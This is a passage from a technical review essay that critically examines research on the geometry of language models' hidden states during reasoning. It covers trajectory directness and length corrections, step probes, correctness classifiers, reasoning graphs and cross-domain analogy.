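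The effect on velocity is also small. A cosine of 0.17 is well above chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but if the rest of each velocity is unrelated, the shared part makes up only about 17% of its squared length. The curvature result looks stronger, but sentence types could produce it too. Two conclusions with the same wording would lie close together and have high curvature between them on every topic.

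The theory of smooth flow adds little evidence. A smooth curve can pass through any finite list of different points, so the claim that the steps lie on one is true of any such list, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't verify smoothness directly. Their proposition that each reasoning step is the sum of many tiny movements holds for any smooth curve, whether or not it represents logical reasoning.

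The models also didn't write any of these arguments. The researchers say that they study understanding rather than generation and can't relate their measures to the accuracy of a model's answers. Their results could show that models represent the structure of an argument they read, but not that models follow such a path when they solve a problem.

### Longer paths are less direct

When models write their own chains of thought, the chains differ in length, and this alone changes their shape. Consider a random walk, in which every move has a length of 1 and a random direction. After N moves, the squared displacement is the sum of N squared lengths plus products of different moves, which average out to zero. The displacement is therefore about √N, while the path has a length of N, so the directness is about

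√N / N = 1 / √N

This gives 0.10 for 100 moves and 0.05 for 400. Models tend to write more on harder problems, so their paths will look less direct on those problems even if they make the same kind of moves.

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, tried to remove this effect. They compared six models trained for reasoning with ordinary counterparts from the same families, using 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once). They recorded the hidden state at every tenth token in five layers, which makes these paths over tokens. (They describe the flows in the earlier study as paths over layers, although those are paths over steps, so even specialists can confuse the two.)

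To measure difficulty, they fitted a Rasch model to the results of 32 language models:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

This gives each problem a difficulty and each language model an ability. If the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. The difficulties correlated at 0.42 to 0.56 with existing measures, such as the problems' ratings on the programming site Codeforces.

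They then fitted a straight line that predicts directness from the logarithm of the chain's length. The difference between the actual and predicted directness shows whether a path is more or less direct than usual for its length. Before this correction, the median correlation between difficulty and directness was −0.73 for reasoning models on programming problems, so harder problems seemed to produce more wandering paths. After the correction, the sign changed:

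| Problems | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Reasoning models and ordinary models differed clearly only in programming. That difference appeared in all five layers, and the correlation was already about as strong in the first tenth of the chain as in the whole chain. On satisfiability problems, both types of model had the same pattern, so reasoning training can't explain it.

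### How much depends on the correction

A straight line in log N doesn't have the same shape as 1/√N. The table shows the results of applying the correction to four random walks that differ only in length.

| Moves | Directness | Fitted line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.090 | +0.010 |
| 400 | 0.050 | 0.061 | −0.011 |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 0.033 | −0.008 |
| 6,400 | 0.013 | 0.004 | +0.009 |

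From 400 moves onwards, longer walks look more direct than expected, even though only their length has changed. If most of the hard problems were in this range, the correction could produce a positive correlation by itself.

Gjølbye and colleagues checked this by correcting with 1/√N instead, which fits a random walk exactly. Both corrections gave nearly the same ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.96. But paths over tokens may not be random walks either. In a random walk, one move gives no information about the next, so successive velocities have an average cosine of 0. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, measured a cosine of about −0.4 in chains of thought from two Llama models on legal, scientific, mathematical and programming tasks.

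That value is close to what independent points would give. Let a, b and c be independent random points around the same centre, and let s be their average squared distance from it. The two moves are b − a and c − b. Point b appears in both with opposite signs, so the dot product of the moves averages −s. Each move has an average squared length of 2s, so the cosine is about −s / 2s = −0.5. The first and last points are, on average, no farther apart than two neighbours, so directness over N moves is about 1/N, which is 0.01 for 100 moves and 0.0025 for 400.

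If the paths in the difficulty study behave in this way, correcting with 1/√N also leaves some of the length effect. A correction that relates the logarithm of directness to the logarithm of length would fit both cases. Gjølbye and colleagues also tried this, and the results for the different models had almost no correlation with the main ones (−0.003). Comparing problems within groups of similar length partly reversed the order (−0.62). They report that the gap between reasoning and ordinary models on programming problems remained after all four corrections, but its size varied.

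They consider the variation in curvature along the path a more stable measure. For reasoning models on programming problems, it correlated negatively with difficulty, meaning that the turns were more uniform on harder problems. But the median correlation ranged from −0.50 to −0.02 across the four corrections, so the effect nearly vanished under one of them.

The study therefore gives strong evidence that raw directness is misleading, and some evidence that reasoning training changes how paths vary with difficulty in programming. I don't yet accept the claim that harder problems lead to more direct paths once length is taken into account, because it depends too much on the choice of correction.

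### Difficulty and the wording of the chain

The corrected path may also reflect the types of sentence the model writes, as in the flow study. Gjølbye and colleagues had three small language models label the sentences in the programming chains, including those that abandon one approach for another and those that express doubt. In the four models that learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the frequency of either type could statistically account for at least 71% of the relation between difficulty and corrected directness. In the other two reasoning models, the estimates were 30% or less. The researchers stress that these figures can't establish a cause, because the labels and the paths come from the same text.

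A probe can read difficulty from hidden states more directly. On programming problems, probes applied during generation explained 22 to 37% of the variation in difficulty for the reasoning models, while simple features of the prompt, such as its length, explained about 4%. But the probes didn't work better on reasoning models than on ordinary ones, so they seem to measure something different from the shape of the path.

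One further test supports this less than it appears to. In one 7-billion-parameter model, Gjølbye and colleagues erased the directions that let a linear probe predict difficulty. The probe's score fell from 0.215 to 0.012, while the correlation between difficulty and corrected directness stayed at 0.483. But the erasure took only three rounds in a space of 3,584 dimensions. Removing so few directions from the recorded states hardly changes the distances between them, so the directness was unlikely to change much anyway.

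### A region for each reasoning step

Length is less of a problem for paths over reasoning steps, because researchers can compare the same step across many solutions. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* with three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, the ordinary assistant (Instruct) and a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 (R1-Distill). The models solved grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The researchers prompted them to begin each step with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and to put a marker before the final answer. They recorded the hidden state at the token just before each step label and before the final-answer marker.

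Sun and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each step to distinguish it from the others. The probe for Step 1 was more than 99% accurate at every layer. Probes for later steps became accurate at deeper layers, and the probe for Step 5 exceeded 90% only after layer 6. Probes trained on one version of the model also worked on the others, usually with more than 90% accuracy at the best layer. They conclude that each step has its own region, that the base model already has these regions, and that the model tracks its progress.

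Some of this has a simpler explanation. The prompt always ends with "Solution:", so the token before "Step 1" will normally be the same in every problem and can be identified at any layer. A similar effect may explain why the end of the reasoning could be identified at layer 0 with more than 99% accuracy in R1-Distill, compared with 80% in Instruct. A vector this early in the model depends mostly on the token itself, and R1-Distill may simply use a distinctive token before its answers. Sun and colleagues instead interpret the result as faster convergence towards a region for finishing.

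For the later steps, the number the model must write next can be derived from the previous number in its own text. A region for Step 4 could therefore reflect counting rather than progress in the argument. To test this, Sun and colleagues generated new solutions without the formatting instructions and split them at natural boundaries such as paragraph breaks. The original probes were 83 to 93% accurate at their best layers, and they did about as well on solutions without "Step" markers. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached only 59%.

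The shuffled probes are too weak a baseline, though. Instruct wrote an average of 4.5 steps per problem, plus the answer marker, so each step accounts for less than a fifth of the points. A probe that always predicted "not this step" would be right about 80% of the time or more, unless the test data contained equal numbers of both classes, and the study mentions balancing only for training. If the test data weren't balanced, the accuracies of 83 or 84% for Steps 2 to 4 would be barely better than that. The accuracies for Step 1 and the final answer, 93 and 92%, are more convincing.

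### Predicting whether the answer is right

Sun and colleagues also compared the paths of correct and incorrect solutions in the last layer of Instruct. The move from Step 1 to Step 2 was about 170 long in both, but the move from the last step to the answer marker averaged 115.0 in correct solutions and 101.6 in incorrect ones.

They then trained a classifier to predict whether the final answer would be correct, using the state just before the answer marker combined with the last move as input. They compared this classifier with several alternatives. The table gives each method's AUROC on new problems at its best layer, averaged over three training runs.

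| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Number of steps | 0.649 |
| Model's word predictions at the end of each step | 0.765 |
| Final state and last move | 0.853 |
| Final state alone | 0.859 |

The comparison with the number of steps and the word predictions is a strength of the study, and most of the signal remained when correct and incorrect solutions had similar lengths (0.847). But the last row undermines Sun and colleagues' claim that correctness depends on how the model reaches its final state as well as on where that state lies. Leaving out the last move did no harm in their repeated runs. The difference of 0.006 is much smaller than the variation between runs, which suggests that the two methods did equally well.

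They call this prediction "mid-reasoning", but the classifier uses a state from after all the steps. In a grade-school problem, the last step usually contains the result. Classifiers that used only the first few steps averaged 0.61 to 0.63 across layers, which is little better than chance.

A detector trained on one type of solution may also depend on how the solution is written. When Sun and colleagues applied their GSM8K classifier to other tasks, its AUROC fell from 0.87 (the best single run) to 0.73 on the harder problems of MATH-500 and 0.64 on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. It fell furthest, to 0.60, on GSM8K itself when the prompt no longer prescribed a format, even though Instruct still used labels such as "Step 1:" in 64.5% of its solutions. Unfamiliar content can't explain this drop, because the task and the model were the same. The classifier must have relied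 heavily on the form of the text, or on exactly where the researchers read the hidden states.

The prediction was of limited practical use even in the original format. When the classifier predicted a wrong answer, Sun and colleagues inserted text that made the model write another step. The classifier flagged about 12% of the 1,319 problems, and 90 of those had wrong answers. The extra step corrected 26 of the 90 but made 14 correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 12 problems. The largest gain they report, 35.4 percentage points, is relative to inserting "Hmm, let me think about this more carefully" into every solution, which lowered accuracy by 36 points.

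*Truth as a Trajectory* (2026), by Damirchi and colleagues, uses paths over layers for the same purpose. According to Gjølbye and colleagues, that study predicted the validity of reasoning better from complete displacement vectors than from single numbers that summarise the motion. This makes sense, because two paths can have the same directness and curvature but lead to different places.

### Does scale change the shape of reasoning?

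Anderson makes the boldest claims about model size. He compared Llama-3 8B with Llama-3.1 70B on more than 25,000 chains of thought and concluded that larger scale changes the structure of reasoning differently in each field. In his terms, legal reasoning "crystallizes" into a simpler form, scientific and mathematical reasoning stays "liquid", and programming reasoning forms a "lattice" of separate strategies.

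The main evidence is the number of principal components needed to capture 95% of the variance, which measures how many dimensions a set of points fills:

| Field | Problems | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5,000 | 501 | 274 |
| Mathematics | 7,473 | 501 | 501 |
| Science | 500 | 237 | 235 |
| Programming | 164 | 115 | 92 |

Anderson calculated these figures from the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so they measure how varied the model's representations of the prompts are, not the paths its reasoning takes. The number of problems also limits the result, because the 164 programming problems can span at most 163 dimensions. Programming would therefore look more compact than law even if its problems were just as varied.

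The number 501 appears three times, probably because the calculation stopped at 500 components without reaching 95% of the variance. If so, mathematics may have changed a great deal between the two models without any effect on the figure, and the size of the fall in law is unknown.

A second measure seems to have a similar problem. Anderson divides the number of dimensions for all the prompts by the typical number for a single path, and he interprets a high ratio as a "tangled" arrangement. In law, the ratio fell from 9.82 in the smaller model to 0.98 in the larger one, which he describes as a tenfold untangling. But in the smaller model, the typical number for a single path was about 51 in both law (501 / 9.82) and science (237 / 4.65). A limit of 50 components per path would explain both figures. In the larger model, the number for law is about 280. Most of the supposed untangling therefore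 comes from this increase, which may have happened only because the limit no longer applied.

Anderson also measured whether the displacements from start to finish point in the same direction. In law, their average cosine with the mean displacement rose from 0.72 to 0.94. This measure does concern the paths, but it doesn't match his categories well, since "liquid" mathematics scored 0.95 to 0.96. The rise could also reflect the format of the text. All the prompts for a task end the same way, and complete answers tend to as well, but Anderson cut generation off after 512 tokens. If the larger model finished more of its legal answers within this limit, its displacements would become more similar without any change in its reasoning.

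He calls the value of −0.4 a universal oscillation and suggests that it arises because attention and feed-forward processing pull the state in opposite directions. But those two operations alternate within each layer, whereas he measured the cosine between moves from one token to the next at the final layer. The calculation with independent points shows that a value near −0.5 doesn't require opposing forces. Different predictions at neighbouring tokens are enough to produce it.

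Finally, Anderson trained networks to predict the last state of a chain from its beginning, which would make it possible to skip the reasoning in between. The best network identified the answer to legal classification questions in 63.6% of cases, 10 percentage points above the baselines. Anderson presents this as a benefit of crystallized geometry, but the chains came from the 8B model, in which he reports that legal reasoning had not crystallized. He leaves a full test on the 70B model to future work.

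The other studies found more continuity than change. In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, the similarities hardly varied between models with 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and Sun and colleagues found their step regions in the base model as well as in its trained versions. These results don't rule out a change at 70 billion parameters. To test for one, researchers would need several sizes from the same generation of models, equal numbers of problems in each field and a calculation without a ceiling.

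## Whether reasoning across distant domains moves between clusters

The chains of thought in the path studies each stay within one subject, such as law or arithmetic. Reasoning can also carry a result from one subject to another. For example, someone who understands traffic could use it to work out something about blood:

1. If more cars enter a stretch of road than leave it, the number of cars on the stretch rises.
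2. The same is true of anything that moves along a channel without appearing or disappearing on the way.
3. Blood doesn't appear or disappear in an unbranched piece of artery.
4. So if more blood enters the piece than leaves it, the volume inside rises and the wall stretches.

Both cases obey one equation, where N is the number of cars or the volume of blood:

change in N per second = inflow − outflow

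Other results about traffic don't apply to arteries. A traffic jam tends to spread backwards because drivers brake when the road ahead is full, but the pulse in an artery travels forwards, faster than the blood itself. Reasoning well from traffic to arteries requires picking out the part of the traffic result that applies to both.

In the cluster picture, a model that writes this argument starts in a "traffic" cluster and moves to a "blood" cluster. The picture rests on four premises:

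1. Domains such as traffic and physiology form separate clusters.
2. At each step, the model's state lies in one of them.
3. An inference that joins two domains appears as a passage from one cluster to the other.
4. The passage helps to produce the inference, and doesn't merely record that the text has changed topic.

### Domain clusters and changes of topic

Domains form clusters in some layers. Doimo and colleagues found that early layers grouped exam questions by subject when the prompt contained worked examples, but late layers grouped them by answer letter. *The Geometry of Reasoning* found that, in the last layer, a shared language made texts much more alike than a shared topic did. A claim about traffic and blood clusters therefore needs to specify the layer and include a comparison with simple word counts.

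The general rule in the second step of the argument mentions neither cars nor blood, so it may lie in neither cluster. K-means would not show this, because it assigns every point to a cluster. Suppose the traffic cluster is centred at (1, 0) and the blood cluster at (0, 1). A step with half its tokens about traffic and half about blood could have an average of (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 from both centres. A tiny change in wording would then determine which cluster k-means assigns the step to.

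If the clusters exist, text can easily move between them without any reasoning. For example, "Traffic was terrible this morning. The doctor says my arteries are fine" changes topic but involves no inference. Finding such a move in a chain of thought is therefore weak evidence about how the model reasons.

### Several concepts in one forward pass

Two-step factual questions are a simpler case of reasoning through an intermediate concept. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. If it answers immediately, any such steps have to happen within one forward pass, the computation that produces a single token.

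*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, examined this question in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers described the model's activity with features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder and traced how the features influenced one another. Features for Dallas, for Texas and for Austin were all active in the same pass. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento.

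This is hard to reconcile with a state that lies in one cluster at a time. A single vector can contain information about several concepts, and a forward pass has many such vectors. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) gives some support to the idea that the model still moves from concept to concept through the layers. In the model it examined, the logit lens showed strong evidence of the intermediate entity by layer 5, and the probability of the final answer rose in the layers above. But the intermediate entity appeared at the token for the first relation and the answer at the token for the second, so no single vector travelled from one to the other, and attention could still draw on the earlier position.

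Texas, Dallas and Austin also belong to one domain, American geography. The result shows that a model can keep several related concepts active at once, but it doesn't test concepts from distant fields.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since jointly replicated and extended the tracing method. Neuronpedia, a website for this kind of research, offers a version of the Dallas example that also traces attention, and supports such graphs for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B. But the traced features leave much unexplained. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a forum post about two questions on capitals, reports an average "replacement" score of 0.53 for its simplified graphs, which means that only about half of the influence from prompt to answer ran through features and the rest involved error terms.

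There may also be no intermediate step. If r₁ is "state containing" and r₂ is "capital of", the answer is r₂(r₁(Dallas)). A model could learn the combined relation and go straight from Dallas to Austin. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) calls it unclear whether models break such questions into steps or encode the combined relation. The Sacramento experiment suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku used the intermediate state, at least for that question.

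In other cases, the intermediate concept seems to be missing even though the model knows the fact. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) studied 1,302 facts about who wrote a work, all of which Qwen2.5-7B could recall. When the prompt ended with "was written by", the logit lens ranked the author among the top ten tokens for 78% of the works. In prompts of the form "The person who wrote [title] died in", the author reached the top ten at the corresponding position for at most 0.1% of works at any layer from 8 to 26. The logit lens can miss information, so this alone doesn't prove that the author was absent.

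The researchers got better evidence by replacing the hidden state at that position in layer 8 with the state the model has when it reads the author's name. Accuracy on 758 two-step questions rose from 0.27 to 0.39. A usable intermediate concept therefore helps, though the model still answered most of the questions incorrectly.

The researchers also tried to make the repair in a general way, by fitting a linear map from the original states to the states for the authors' names. They fitted the map on half of the authors, but accuracy on the other half stayed between 0.23 and 0.27, so it didn't help. This counts against a shared linear map from works to authors. Merullo and colleagues found that rare relations are less linear, which suggests that a shared map from traffic to blood is even less likely.

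### Reasoning graphs

A chain of thought gives the model many forward passes, so its steps could visit different clusters even if each pass involves several concepts. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Reasoning*, used such visits to draw a graph for each problem:

1. Split each chain at its line breaks and average the hidden states in each line, usually at a layer 90% of the way up the model.
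2. Pool the averages from all the problems in a dataset and divide them into 200 clusters with k-means. Each cluster is a node.
3. For each problem, connect the nodes in the order in which the chain visits them. The length of each connection is the distance between the two cluster centres.

A cycle occurs when a chain leaves a node and later returns to it. For example, the path 4, 21, 4, 15, 4 returns to node 4 twice. The diameter measures how far the graph extends. It is the length of the longest route among the shortest routes from each node to every other node it can reach.

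The main comparison was between Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. On three sets of mathematics problems, the reasoning model's graphs contained cycles more often and had larger diameters. Its graphs averaged about five cycles per problem. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that returning to earlier states and exploring more widely help the model reason.

These clusters group lines by kind of operation, not by domain. One contains multiplications, including one about a leg of a journey; another contains additions, including one about chairs; and a third contains lines with "wait", where the model reconsiders. A chain of reasoning about traffic and blood might therefore appear in such a graph as a move from stating a rule to applying it. But the study couldn't really test for domain clusters, because all the problems were mathematical and the published nodes are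 only a few representative examples.

The number of cycles also depends on length. Suppose a chain moves at random among 200 clusters and always changes cluster from one step to the next. The probability that it returns to some cluster at least once is:

| Steps in the chain | Probability of a return |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 50 | 99.8% |

Reasoning models write far more than base models. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave the same two models simple block-stacking puzzles. Qwen2.5-32B wrote an average of 71 tokens per puzzle, and the reasoning version wrote 2,387. A gap of this size on mathematics problems could produce many more cycles even if both models moved at random. Longer chains can also visit more nodes, so their graphs can have larger diameters.

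Minegishi and colleagues report no correction for chain length. They repeated the test with 50 and 100 clusters, and the reasoning model still had more cycles, but changing the number of clusters doesn't make the chains equally long. They could have compared chains cut to the same number of steps. They also define the cycle count as the largest number of return visits to any one node. Shuffling the steps doesn't change how often a chain visits each node, so the count would hardly change. It therefore contains little information about the order of the reasoning, which is what matters for movement between clusters.

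Some other results depend on the scale of the hidden states. Diameters increased in deeper layers, which Minegishi and colleagues interpret as broader exploration. But hidden-state vectors tend to be longer in later layers, which increases the distances between cluster centres even if the pattern of visits stays the same. Scale also affects the small-world index, which is high when a graph has tight local groups and short routes between them. The reasoning model's index was about six times the base model's. The formula compares route lengths measured as distances with a random baseline that counts connections, so doubling every hidden state would halve the index.

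The 14-billion-parameter reasoning model is the clearest case of movement that doesn't help. On one set of competition problems, all of its graphs contained cycles, a slightly higher share than for the 32-billion version, but it was less accurate. Minegishi and colleagues found that the smaller model kept switching between languages and suggest that this caused the extra cycles. If they are right, a change of language can look like a return to an earlier stage of reasoning.

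A comparison of training data doesn't show whether wider graphs cause better reasoning. Minegishi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on two versions of a dataset of 1,000 examples. The version that led to larger diameters also led to higher accuracy on the 30 competition problems, 56.7% compared with 50.0%, but this is a difference of only two problems. Better data could also have independently improved accuracy and lengthened the reasoning chains.

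### Random walks through training text

Reasoning graphs build on an earlier theory of how training makes reasoning possible. *Understanding the Reasoning Ability of Language Models* (Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2024) proposed that training text resembles random walks on a graph of concepts, where arguments in the text connect one concept to the next. A model trained on many such walks can then connect concepts that never appeared together.

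Wang and colleagues tested this on knowledge graphs, which store facts as two entities and a relation, such as "France, neighbour of, Spain". They trained a small model from scratch on random walks through a graph and tested it on missing facts. Every entity and relation had its own new token, so the model couldn't use prior knowledge of the words.

They compared the model's predictions with a formula that adds up different routes to an answer. The score of an entity e₂ as the answer for an entity e₁ and a relation r is

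score = Σ w(h) × P(e₂ | e₁, h)

Here h is a rule, such as "a country is located where its neighbour is located", w(h) is the rule's weight for the relation r, and P is the probability that a random walk from e₁ reaches e₂ by following that rule. Suppose a country has four links in the graph, two of them to neighbours in Europe, and each neighbour has five links, one of them to "Europe". Each route has a probability of 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/20, so P is 1/10 and the rule contributes w(h)/10.

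On the two graphs they analysed this way, the model's predictions were closer to the weighted sum than to a sum in which all rules counted equally. The model was at least about as accurate as the weighted sum. In a second experiment, they rearranged the steps of existing solutions to mathematics problems into new walks. Further training on these walks improved results on three datasets.

This supports a graph in the training data, but not necessarily step-by-step movement through the model's hidden states. The formula adds many routes together, and the small model gives its answer in one forward pass. The model could link traffic to blood through texts about pipes, queues and conserved quantities all at once, without going through them in turn. Wang and colleagues call their account one of many valid explanations.

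*The Geometry of Reasoning* objects to graph models of reasoning because they suggest random walks between separate nodes. The researchers accept that this fits the noisy behaviour of isolated embeddings, but when each step's embedding draws on all the text before it, they see smooth, directed movement that a graph can't explain.

This objection is partly right, because the next node in a simple random walk depends only on the current one, while a model's next step can depend on everything it has written so far. A chain of reasoning can reach the blood cluster and still use the rule about cars. But a graph doesn't require a random walk, and its connections can have directions and depend on earlier steps. The graph and the curve are also two ways to describe the same points. Researchers could test whether the graph loses something important by measuring how much better they can predict the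 next cluster from the whole path than from the current cluster alone.

### Matching relations instead of moving

A rival explanation of cross-domain reasoning is that the model uses a relation the two domains share, without its state moving between them. For example, cars are to a road as blood is to an artery, so a rule about the first pair can also apply to the second. If both pairs are in the text, attention can compare them directly.

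Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, tested three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They excluded cases in which the model didn't know one of the two facts, or could answer without the first pair and so didn't need the analogy.

To locate the information that mattered, the researchers stopped the last token from drawing on particular earlier tokens. In Qwen2.5-14B, blocking "Persuasion" had little effect, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers changed many answers. The researchers then inserted hidden states from these positions into another prompt and had the model describe them. Facts about the people and books appeared about equally often for correct and incorrect analogies, but the relation "author of" appeared much less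 often for incorrect ones. This suggests that failures involve missing information about the relation. However, the prompts for the relation also named the other member of the pair, so the model could have inferred part of the description from that name.

Lee and colleagues next tried to correct the failures by replacing the first pair with one from a successful analogy that used the same relation. If the model still failed, they copied the hidden state at the second item, such as "Jane Austen", into the position of "as".

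| Failures corrected | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a new first pair | 38.4% | 35.6% | 32.3% |
| By copying, among the rest | 38.1% | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| Overall | 61.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |

They conclude that models have separate difficulties with extracting the relation from the first pair and applying it to the second. People mainly have trouble extracting the relation.

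Both percentages need a baseline. Suppose any first pair leads to the right answer 35% of the time through accidents of wording. Replacing the pairs in failed analogies would then correct 35% of them, even if the new pairs were no better than the old ones. Substituting random pairs with the same relation would show whether pairs from successful analogies work better. For the copying experiment, Lee and colleagues tried every combination of layers and reported the best one, which favours the method unless they test that combination on new cases. Copying a state from an unrelated item would be a useful control. The experiments also covered only three relations, each connecting things of the same kind, such as two books and their authors. They show that relations matter, but not that the models can carry a relation between distant domains.

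### Matching whole stories

Story analogies come closer to the traffic example because corresponding elements can differ greatly. Lee and colleagues gave models a story and two alternatives, one with an analogous structure and one with similar nouns. They counted a response as correct only if the model chose the analogous story with the alternatives in both orders.

To measure how well two stories match, they looked for pairs of tokens that were each other's most similar token in the other story. The alignment score is the number of these pairs divided by the number of tokens in the shorter story. For example, suppose the relevant tokens have these cosine similarities:

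| | blood | artery |
|---|---|---|
| **car** | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **road** | 0.2 | 0.6 |

"Car" and "blood" match, and so do "road" and "artery", so the score is 2/2 = 1. If the similarity between "car" and "artery" were 0.55 instead, the nearest token to "car" would be "artery", but the nearest token to "artery" would still be "road". Only one pair would match, and the score would be 0.5.

When the models chose correctly, the analogous story consistently had a higher alignment score than the distractor, especially in the middle layers. When they chose incorrectly, the distractor scored higher in most layers. In one successful example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". Shared nouns should make the distractor align better, so they can't explain why the analogous story scored higher when the models chose correctly. The two sets of tokens can match without changing position, so none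 of these results requires the model's state to move from one domain to another.

Lee and colleagues trained probes to distinguish analogous pairs of stories from pairs with similar nouns, and the probes averaged 82.9% accuracy in layers 20 to 30. But the analogous stories were designed to share few entities with the original, while the distractors shared many nouns, so a probe that detected only repeated words could do well by labelling pairs with little overlap as analogous. They also didn't change the alignment to see whether the model's choice would change, so alignment may accompany a correct choice without causing it.

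In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) tested whether analogous stories can be recognised from hidden states. They used 872 short stories that people had written to illustrate proverbs, and counted two stories as analogous if they illustrated the same one. For each story, the method ranked a list of others. They scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is 1 when all the analogous stories come first.

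In small Llama 3 models, ranking stories by cosine similarity scored only 0.32, and the best trained probe scored 0.35. Asking the models directly also gave 0.35, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.82. McGovern and colleagues conclude that the Llama models encode narrative analogies weakly and have equally weak access to them. Even this may overstate their ability. When asked directly, the two Llama models placed an analogous story above an unrelated one only 45% and 49% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A score of 0.35 is therefore about what chance gives on those lists, and if the probes' lists were similar, the probes may be little better than chance too. Analogous stories evidently don't form tight clusters in these models.

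The study's title refers to a second task, finding parallel phrases in Augustine's sermons. Probes scored 0.93, while the Llama models scored below 0.18 when asked directly. The researchers interpret the gap as knowledge that the models have but can't use. However, a ranking based only on how close together two phrases are in the sermon scored 0.98. The probes used hidden states from the complete text, which may contain information about position. In the direct questions, the researchers shuffled the phrases to remove this clue. The missing clue could therefore explain the gap without any hidden knowledge of rhetoric.

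### Old words with new roles

Words from unrelated domains can develop similar representations when they play the same role. Kharlapenko and colleagues studied this with Blocksworld, a set of puzzles in which the model rearranges blocks by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking them. The "Mystery" version keeps the same rules but replaces the usual names with unrelated words, so "attack" may mean "pick up" and "craves" may mean "is on top of".

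QwQ-32B, a model trained to write long chains of thought, solved 96% of the puzzles with the usual names and 35% with the original Mystery names. Across 15 sets of names, its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%. The hardest sets included those drawn from one domain, such as legal proceedings or gardening, and those with reversible pairs such as "open" and "close". Sets that mixed unrelated words were easier. The ordinary meanings of words apparently interfere more when the words are already related, so associations within one domain may get in the way of reasoning about another.

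One set used random strings as names. QwQ-32B recognised the underlying puzzle, translated the strings back to the usual actions in its chain of thought, and needed only about 2,000 tokens rather than 15,000 to 20,000. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included some version of these puzzles, so they left this set out of their analysis of the hidden states.

For the other sets, they averaged the hidden states of each action word at intervals of 200 tokens, then subtracted the mean over the four actions to remove what the actions have in common. As the chain of thought continued, the vectors for different names of the same action (for example, "attack" in one set and "illuminate" in another, both meaning "pick up") became more similar, until the similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens.

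The representations of words from both domains move towards a shared role, whereas in the cluster picture the reasoning moves from one domain to the other. In the traffic example, the representations of "car" and "blood" might both come to encode something that flows through a channel and stays constant in total amount.

Some of the similarity may have simpler causes. Stacking and unstacking involve two blocks, while picking up and putting down involve one, so different words for the same action occur in similar sentences. The vectors for stacking and unstacking were indeed closer to each other than to the other two. Kharlapenko and colleagues also emphasise that different actions became increasingly dissimilar, but the subtraction makes this almost inevitable because it makes the average vectors for the four actions add up to zero. If a word's dot product with the average for its own action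 rises, its dot products with the other three must fall by the same total.

Their interventions provide evidence that they could not get from similar sentences alone. They took vectors from late in successful chains and mixed them into the same action words early in new chains, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. Each edited state was two thirds the original and one third the added vector, rescaled to the original's length. From layer 20 onwards, vectors averaged over all the sets of names improved accuracy the most, then vectors from the same set, then random vectors. Some gains reached 10 percentage points, but the average was lower. In the first ten layers, random vectors helped too, possibly because they disrupted the words' misleading ordinary meanings.

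The average vectors help, which suggests that their useful part doesn't depend much on the original domain of the words. But the formula for the average includes the set being tested, so this isn't a pure test of transfer between names. A fairer test would leave that set out.

The representations also seem less important than these gains suggest. When Kharlapenko and colleagues subtracted the adapted vectors at the best choice of layers, accuracy was only 2.9% lower than when they subtracted shuffled ones. The model even kept reasonable accuracy when they replaced all the actions with a single vector. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, adapted in a similar way when it read QwQ-32B's chains, but on its own it solved none of the Mystery puzzles with the original names. Adapting the representations is therefore not enough to solve a puzzle. The researchers suggest that reasoning training mainly teaches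 the model to write the long context in which the adaptation occurs.

### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

To separate an inference between domains from a change of topic, researchers could compare four kinds of text:

| | The model must infer the answer | The text states the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Traffic, then blood** | A rule about a road settles a question about an artery | The text describes a road and then says what happens in an artery |
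| **Traffic, then traffic** | A rule about one road settles a question about another | The text describes one road and then says what happens on another |

The texts should match in length, language, number of steps and order of sentence types, and the texts in each row should share nearly all their vocabulary. If the path from traffic to blood looks the same whether or not the model has to infer anything, it reflects only the change of topic.

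The model mustn't be able to answer from memory. As in Lee and colleagues' study, researchers would check that it understands both domains but fails without the rule about the road. An invented rule would be safer than a real one, because the training data may contain the answer to a real question about arteries. The model should answer with a neutral label such as "A" or "B". Otherwise, an edit that holds it in the traffic cluster could lower its score just by making words about blood less likely.

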